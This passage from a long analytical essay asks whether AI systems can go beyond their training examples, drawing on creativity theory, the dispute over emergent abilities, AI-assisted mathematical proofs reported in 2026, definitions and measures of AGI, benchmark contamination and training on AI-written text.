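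Transformation changes the rules so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Chemists assumed that the carbon atoms in a molecule form open chains until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the six in benzene form a ring. Boden counts an idea as transformational if the earlier rules could not have generated it.

Many sceptics accept that machines combine and explore but deny that they transform. It is hard to say whether people pass this test either. For two thousand years, mathematicians' failed attempts to prove one of Euclid's axioms drew attention to it. The inventors of non-Euclidean geometry then replaced that axiom with its denial. Einstein built general relativity on a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed sixty years earlier.

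In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins stated the difficulty precisely. Exploring means searching through everything a set of rules allows, and transforming means replacing those rules with others. But someone looking for better rules is also searching, in a larger space made up of sets of rules. Kekulé's ring is outside the space of open chains but inside the space of all possible arrangements of atoms.

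Whether a discovery counts as transformational depends on how broadly the critic defines the old space of ideas. If that space includes everything people could have reached by changing known rules, hardly any human discovery is transformational. If it includes only what specialists were actually considering, some machine results might be. A critic can choose either standard but has to apply the same one to people and machines.

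### Weak and strong emergence

Talk of intelligence "emerging" from training raises a similar problem. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it follows from lower-level principles but is unexpected given them, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the lower level even in principle.

The standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid switches on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. One pattern of five cells, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. The rules don't mention gliders or movement, but anyone can work out where a glider will go by applying them. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

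A program's output follows from its weights, its input and any random numbers it draws, so its behaviour can only be weakly emergent. If new intelligence had to be strongly emergent, a program that did everything a person can do would not qualify, and neither would human reasoning, assuming the brain follows the laws of physics. Arguments about what machines will learn to do can therefore only be about weak emergence.

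### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined the word more narrowly in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, small versions of the language model GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

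Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
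|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model gets steadily better at producing each digit of an answer, its score seems to leap suddenly if only fully correct answers count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

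The reply weakened but did not refute the claim that abilities appear abruptly. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even on smoother scores. All-or-nothing scoring is also often right, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Both sides accepted that large models could add numbers that small ones couldn't. They disagreed about how suddenly this happens and whether anyone can predict it, which makes little difference to the second premise. Addition was also a poor test of that premise, because the training text contains plenty of sums.

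David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell set a higher standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They point out that in complexity science, a property is emergent if a much simpler description can replace the detailed one, as temperature and pressure replace the positions of countless molecules. A rising test score doesn't show that a model has such a property. Researchers would have to find a small set of variables inside the model that accounts for what it does. Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, has a capability without being intelligent. They associate emergent intelligence with solving problems faster and with fewer resources over time.

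Some small networks meet part of this standard. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict orbits and found that a simple formula could recover either the force of gravity or the shape of an ellipse from inside them. Researchers have no comparable account of what happens inside a large model when it finds a research-level proof, so they have to judge the 2026 results by the proofs and by how people obtained them.

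### A fluid whose speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In three dimensions, with suitable units, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure and f any outside force. Δu represents viscosity, which smooths the motion. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

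If an outside force is allowed, anyone can write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would drive it. That force will normally become infinite too. It is difficult to find a flow whose terms in the equation all become enormous but cancel almost exactly, so that the remaining force stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a strategy for this. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it by writing the equation as N(u) = f. Start with a smooth flow u₁ and its force f₁, then add a rapidly oscillating correction u₂:

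N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂

The correction has to be fairly large while the extra force f₂ stays tiny. Repeating the step with ever finer corrections should give a flow that blows up under a smooth force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's forces were not quite smooth. In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to get smooth forces for two related systems, one of which was the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity). Tao wrote on 7 September that completing the construction for Navier–Stokes looked "very feasible".

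OpenAI announced a proof the next day. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together as agents, exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first copies started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while its energy stays finite. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in a version that allows an outside force.

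OpenAI credits the agents with the mathematics, but its staff steered the search at several points. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to find a blowup. They also set easier problems. When about a hundred agents solved one of these, blowup in the Euler equations without any outside force, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used an AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others.

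The dispute over credit is about what OpenAI knew of the pair's work. OpenAI acknowledges that it started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which it later traced to Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI finished the job with a single prompt sent after it had heard about the pair's work. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the Euler solution used totally different means. Even the rumour was useful to OpenAI,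 because it suggested that such problems could now be solved.

By Boden's classification, this looks like fairly bold exploration. Experts expected the result and had published a strategy that might lead to it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without a force. Still, the proof contained ideas that specialists consider worth reusing. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), by mathematicians at Fudan University, simplifies the construction and says that it uses two of OpenAI's ideas. This reuse is better evidence of a new method than the theorem alone, because a method is something others can use again. It also shows that a verdict can come too early. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity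 learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they had learned little from the solution.

People did more of the thinking in work on a related equation. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), which concerns fluid in a porous medium such as rock, describes how mathematicians used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the key elements of the earlier proof. Claude's first version of the new result stayed close to that proof and was far too complicated. The mathematicians simplified it with their own ideas and left the delicate bookkeeping to the models.

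In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without any outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. The proof builds an approximate solution on a computer and then shows that an exact one lies nearby.

### Two results in theoretical computer science

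The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis put forward in 2009, concerns how much a quantum computer can save by reading less of its input. Take a polynomial P of degree d whose variables are n bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much P changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture holds that some bit always has an influence of at least

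(variance of P ÷ d)^C

for some fixed number C. The link to quantum computers is that if one of them reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat. On most inputs it can soon estimate the quantum computer's answer, and the number of reads it needs is at most a fixed power of T. Mathematicians already had a weaker bound that shrinks exponentially with d, but this leaves room for an exponential quantum advantage.

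The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported that month, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, that the company's research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Genewein and colleagues list the proof among recent AI achievements and note that it has a Lean version. Aaronson wrote that human experts have gone through the proof and understand it. The system found an argument that specialists had not found in seventeen years, though people had supplied the exact statement to prove and the reason it mattered.

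The other result is about an older problem, finding a minimum spanning tree. Suppose a company knows the cost of every possible cable link between a set of towns. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects all the towns. Since 1995 computer scientists have had a method whose average running time is proportional to the number of links, m, but it makes random choices. The best guaranteed time for a method without random choices was m multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly.

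On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to m. In an account Aaronson quotes in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they say that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to check, simplify and clarify. This testimony carries weight because researchers normally have good reason to claim ideas for themselves.

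The AI's method may not be the first to run in linear time. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that is as fast as any method that works by comparing costs, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine its running time. If the AI's method also works only by comparing costs, as the open question required, then theirs must run in linear time too. The AI would then have contributed a second linear-time method and shown that linear time is possible.

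### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the function that begins

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and that mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis places every zero on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. It follows that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x·log x.

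Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certify it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

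Mathematicians had long known how to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for certain curves over finite number systems. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov in 1969, relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats. If someone constructs one with a root repeated m times at each of N points, then N is at most D/m. With a degree of 1,000 and roots repeated 50 times, there can be at most 20 points. Mathematicians can detect repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial. The difficulty with ordinary primes is that nobody has a good way to differentiate whole numbers.

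*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to carry them over, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He singles out Claude's proposal to chain together theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift playing the role of one repetition of a root. For primes up to X, the chain has √X lifts, so about a thousand for primes up to a million.

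If Alpöge's account is accurate, an old tool has been put to a new use, on a scale nobody had considered. It is harder to tell how much of the idea was Claude's alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, observes that, unlike other recent results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the system. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts the months of guided work with OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with one of OpenAI's announcements, about a determinant named after Stepanov, so another company's AI had done some of the groundwork.

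Mathematicians argue more about what it means to be an author than about who was first. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while Alpöge writes of Claude as a colleague. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, took a position that also applies to novelty when he wrote about an earlier result, OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. He observed that the model used difficult mathematics that people had produced, but thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

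Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, in March 2026, Tao said the hypothesis was so prized because mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they were right, the proof contains one or the other. They may have been wrong, and Williams thinks the proof's length and rough state make it too early to tell. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to other fields. That could mean a new connection or a very large combination of known ones. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and the experts whom Quanta Magazine consulted could not understand Alpöge's outline. Although the theorem is certain, judging whether its ideas are new will require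 people who understand them.

### Old techniques and reused ideas

Other results of 2026 involved much less invention. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order, from which one can generate the others. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Between August and November, searches with AI found curves that were new in history and raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

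The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

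Khanna, Putterman and Song credit one of those models, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the main ideas of their algorithm. Both findings can be true. A system can propose many algorithms, and people can test them and discard any that are incorrect or too slow. There is no such test for choosing an interesting question or recognising the key finding in a set of data, and a model that stops at its first attempt gets no signal that a better one exists.

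The famous proofs are also a selected sample. OpenAI had its agents try every open Millennium problem and announced a full solution to one in September. Failures rarely make the news, so the successes show what these systems can do but not how often they succeed. Epoch AI's tasks come closer to measuring ordinary performance, though six models working on a research group's tasks are also a narrow sample.

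### Abilities, minds and how the systems were built

The results of 2026 include new outputs and at least some new methods. Whether they include a new ability depends on how one describes the ability. People have proved theorems for more than two thousand years, but AI systems have now proved theorems that the best specialists had failed to prove for decades. No single human example had shown that level of performance, so in parts of mathematics AI systems have passed the limit in the strongest version of the argument.

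None of these proofs is clear evidence of a kind of ability that humans lack altogether. People could follow the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and the Fudan mathematicians could rebuild and simplify the Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann proof is the nearest candidate, because nobody could read its quarter of a million pages closely enough to vouch for them. But Alpöge expects mathematicians to shorten it enormously, after which it may look like ordinary, if brilliant, number theory.

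There is even less evidence of a new kind of mind. Ten thousand copies of one model exchanging millions of messages are organised quite unlike a person, but somewhat like a research community, and we can't tell from theorems whether that difference matters. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the September result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superhuman at one game, and few people thought it was a mind of any kind. Whether today's far more general systems should be called "intelligent" is a separate question.

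These systems also learned from more than examples. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning as well as on text, and OpenAI's agents could also run code, read a stored copy of the internet and build on one another's partial results. A defender of the original argument can therefore say that the proofs don't refute its second premise, that learning only from examples rules out new intelligence, but must then give up its first premise, that AI systems learn only from examples.

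## Whether any artificial intelligence exists yet

The third premise, that no example of artificial intelligence exists, could mean at least three things: that nothing people have built is intelligent, that nobody has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or that training data contain no examples of artificial intelligence. The first reading is false unless "intelligence" means something other than what a system can do. Whether the second is true depends on how one defines AGI. The third was nearly true until a few years ago and is now false.

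### Three people who deny that AI exists

Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri, objects mainly to the name "artificial intelligence". Julia and Khayat (2019), in *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Julia calls the term a misnomer because it describes what people wished computers could do. He would keep the initials but have them stand for "augmented intelligence". In a conference talk with the same title as the book, he worries that unrealistic promises will make people give up on machine learning while it is still in its infancy.

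A new name wouldn't change what the programs can do, but Julia also makes testable claims. He thinks a program has almost no chance of recognising a cat at night if its training pictures didn't include one. But if the program has practised on cats by day and dogs by night, only the combination is new, and learners with varied enough data often handle new combinations. He also says these systems "don't invent anything new", which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

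Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, published "There Is No A.I." in *The New Yorker* in April 2023. In a *Tablet* essay from that January (Lanier, 2023), he calls AI "a mystification" behind which people are collaborating in a new way. In an interview with UnHerd, he describes chatbots as giant mash-ups of human work and defends this view on practical grounds. He says people who think they face an alien intelligence don't know what to do about it, whereas people who see a collaboration can trace an output to its sources and pay the contributors. He calls his framing "equally valid, but actionable". Adopting that framing could be good advice even if the machines are intelligent, so his argument doesn't support the third premise.

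Lanier makes two further claims that do concern the machines. The first is that they contain no representation of ideas. Some small networks do, since researchers have recovered the force of gravity from one and an arrangement of numbers on circles from another, though nobody has such a full account of a large model. The second is that if someone can't tell a chatbot from a person, the machine may have improved, or the judge may have lowered their standards. This is a fair objection to tests that rely on impressions. It doesn't apply to a proof that a checking program accepts, because the program uses the same rules for every proof.

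Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists anywhere. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 he called the concept "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes an earlier argument of his. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. A brain can learn almost none of these ways. LeCun thinks that if someone shuffled the fibres at random, the brain could not learn to see as well as before.

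*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, adds that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough. Hassabis is largely describing an idealised brain, while Goldfeder and colleagues are largely describing a real one.

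LeCun's argument doesn't support the third premise. If there is no general intelligence, people don't have it either, so a machine could match people without it. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for machines that can learn to exceed humans at anything important. LeCun does think that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and he said so again at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But that prediction is about one design, and he is working on another, in which systems learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory input.

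### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass for a person in conversation without, in his view, having any intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible remark a judge might open with and write a sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the judge might say next, and so on until the conversation ends. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far and type the stored reply. Block concluded that a system's intelligence depends on how it produces its behaviour, and not just on the behaviour.

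Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge has only ten sensible choices for each word, their first 100 words can take 10^100 forms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, correctly replies that the machine's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. He adds that when we judge a stranger to be intelligent from what they say, we also rely on knowing that they are human and aren't reading the answers off a phone. He thinks the same inference fails for a computer, because what we know about how it came to give its answers is quite different.

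But the table's size does affect what we can infer about real machines. A model with a trillion weights cannot store 10^100 replies, so if it answers new questions well, it must compute the answers. The computation may be shallow, as it was in the transformer that predicted orbits by rules of thumb. Still, a table can't explain the proofs of 2026, because the programmers of Block's machine would have had to enter each proof in advance, and nobody had found those proofs yet.

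In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give more realistic cases of good behaviour with an unfamiliar cause. Pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason about people. Language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was, but the models gave confident verdicts where there was little evidence and the humans withheld judgment. In the second case, the difference in method affected the results, so researchers could measure it.

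*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. By this definition, a chess program has a little intelligence, a language model has more, and the first reading of the premise is false. A defender can keep the premise true by requiring something further, such as consciousness or thinking the way people do, and that is a legitimate use of the word. But a machine without intelligence in that sense might still do everything an intelligent person can do, so we could learn nothing about machines' abilities from an argument that they will never acquire it.

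### The claim that human-level AI is already here

The second reading is more plausible, but Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth across subjects and depth within them, but not perfection, since no person is perfect.

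Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that this is already more than we ask of a person. The discoveries made later in the year are at least candidates for the third.

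Several philosophers replied in the comments at Daily Nous. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, even though controlling a body is one of the things humans do. Will Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. He thinks Chen and colleagues argue far too quickly when they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

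Another objection is that a child learns from much less data than a language model. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. This answers the objection if intelligence is what a system can do now, but not if it is the ability to learn. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, takes the second view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better. Many disputes about AGI are about which of these definitions to use, and this distinction is one of the two ways Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI.

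Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who published a shorter version of their reply in *Nature*, object that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term "AGI". They argue that it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, which high benchmark scores don't establish.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith made a detailed case against such scores in October 2026. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix faults in real software, on which top systems scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on this test in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, a sign that the solutions were in their training data. Leading models initially scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that draws on non-public code, though its tasks are also longer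 and harder.

Contamination also affects tests of knowledge. When researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could fill it in, which is difficult to explain unless the question was in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects all forms of contamination. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

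Some of their evidence suggests scores were too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Contamination doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, and it can't explain results that were in no training set. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge and Claude produced theirs in November 2026, so no model could have memorised one. Such results are limited as evidence for AGI because they come from one field, and general intelligence has to be broad.

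ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of flexibility. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Earlier models scored around 1%, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot handle new situations, although the organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

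### Putting a number on AGI

Preserving the model's reasoning raised its score by 37 points, so the model's main difficulty in those environments seems to have been memory. Memory was also the clearest gap in the most systematic attempt to measure AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a well-tested psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted human tests for each, and gave each ability ten points. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists these results:

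| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By this definition AGI did not exist in 2025. The zero for storing memories reflects the limit on continual learning that Byrnes described.

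The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed even if it couldn't retain anything new, and asks whether anyone would call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores so that strengths don't fully make up for weaknesses. A strict version multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which lowers GPT-5's total from 57 to zero because one of its scores is zero.

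Even a perfect total would leave open whether a system can cope with conditions it has never met. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this is different from covering many areas, which is what the test measures. The project's website lists no total for any model newer than GPT-5. Models have since improved on other tests, so 57% is probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

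Public claims about AGI are usually much vaguer. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", he gave no definition. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, pointed this out within hours. Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition, but he judged Huang's claim by the terms of a bet instead, which require a machine to complete at least eight of ten listed tasks. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. It says AGI is here by Forrester's own definition, but "just barely competent". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they weren't very good.

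### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this disagreement will persist because people and machines cannot be placed on a single scale. A system can pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, and do well at some and very badly at others. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each kind counts, and equally reasonable choices will give the same machine very different scores.

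Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. We should therefore expect even very capable systems to make mistakes no person would make. For example, an image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, this mistake would place the classifier far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to an optical illusion, which exposes a blind spot in human vision without showing that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score shows little about a machine's other abilities, because the link between IQ scores and wider abilities holds at best for humans.

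If they are right, a machine might overtake people in one field after another without ever matching the full range of human abilities. Someone who defines AGI as a system that can do everything a person can do could still say truthfully that it does not exist, long after machines had become better than people at most things.

So the second reading is true under demanding definitions, such as those that require lasting memory or independent goals, and false under looser ones. Its truth can change when the definition changes, even if no machine does, so it is a weak basis for a claim about what machines can never learn.

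### Training data that AI systems wrote

On the third reading, no training data contain examples of artificial intelligence. This was nearly true before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but chatbots now produce a great deal of the text on the web. In April 2025 the marketing-software company Ahrefs ran a detection program on 900,000 new web pages and estimated that 74% contained some AI-written text. The figure is rough because detectors make mistakes. One visible effect is that replies from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, sometimes identified it as ChatGPT.

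Engineers also deliberately train models on text generated by other models, and these cases show most clearly how such text affects a model's abilities. About 40% of the pretraining data for phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released in 2024, was synthetic text from other models. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o, its main teacher, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its much larger model R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone.

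In chess, examples from a machine can be far better than any from people. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Stockfish evaluate the possible moves in positions from ten million games, then trained a transformer to predict the evaluations. Their 2024 paper reports that the network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, without searching ahead. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on games by weak human players reached about 1500. The DeepMind network was also about five times larger, but the quality of the examples surely accounts for much of the difference.

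Text about AI systems can also affect how a model behaves. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that answered every question in German. When they asked a model to act as that chatbot, it replied in German, although its new training data described this behaviour but contained no examples of it. This worked only if the data gave each description in many different wordings.

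Training on AI-written text can also harm models. Experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2024 made this problem, called model collapse, widely known. By the ninth generation of models, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid this collapse if engineers keep the original human data and add the new text to it. Nobody outside the companies that make the largest commercial models can say how much the AI-written text on the web has helped or harmed those models.

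The third reading is therefore false. The data now include examples of artificial intelligence at work, and some of them, such as Stockfish's evaluations and the new proofs, are better than anything people had produced.

### If there were no examples

It was nearly true, though, when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The training text could have included very little writing by language models, and none by a model as good as GPT-3. GPT-3 still learned to write, from human text. If GPT-3 counts as artificial intelligence, it acquired a kind of intelligence it had no example of, and the second premise is false. If it doesn't count, the third premise may still be true, but only in the sense that nobody has built an artificial intelligence yet.

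Every invention lacks an example until somebody makes the first one. No nuclear reactor existed in 1941, but physicists in Chicago started one up in December 1942. The lack of an example would matter only if a first example were impossible, and the argument's only support for that is its second premise. A learner with no example of AGI can also learn from text written by humans, whom Hendrycks and colleagues call "the only existing example of general intelligence".

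## Whether the argument is a reason not to worry about AI

People often use the argument as reassurance. If a machine cannot go beyond its examples, they reason, it cannot become dangerous in ways those examples do not show. For instance, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a University of Bath press release about a study of emergent abilities, states that language models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction and so remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath who worked on the study, dismissed the fear that a model will do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous".

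The study's experiments suggested that what language models can do comes from memory, skill with language, and the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, cautioned that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", and mentioned fake news as one threat. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) told policymakers to concentrate on existing threats of that sort, though he allowed that a completely different technology might be more dangerous.

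### What the reassurance assumes

The safety version needs more premises than the original argument:

1. A machine that learns from examples cannot behave in ways that its examples do not show.
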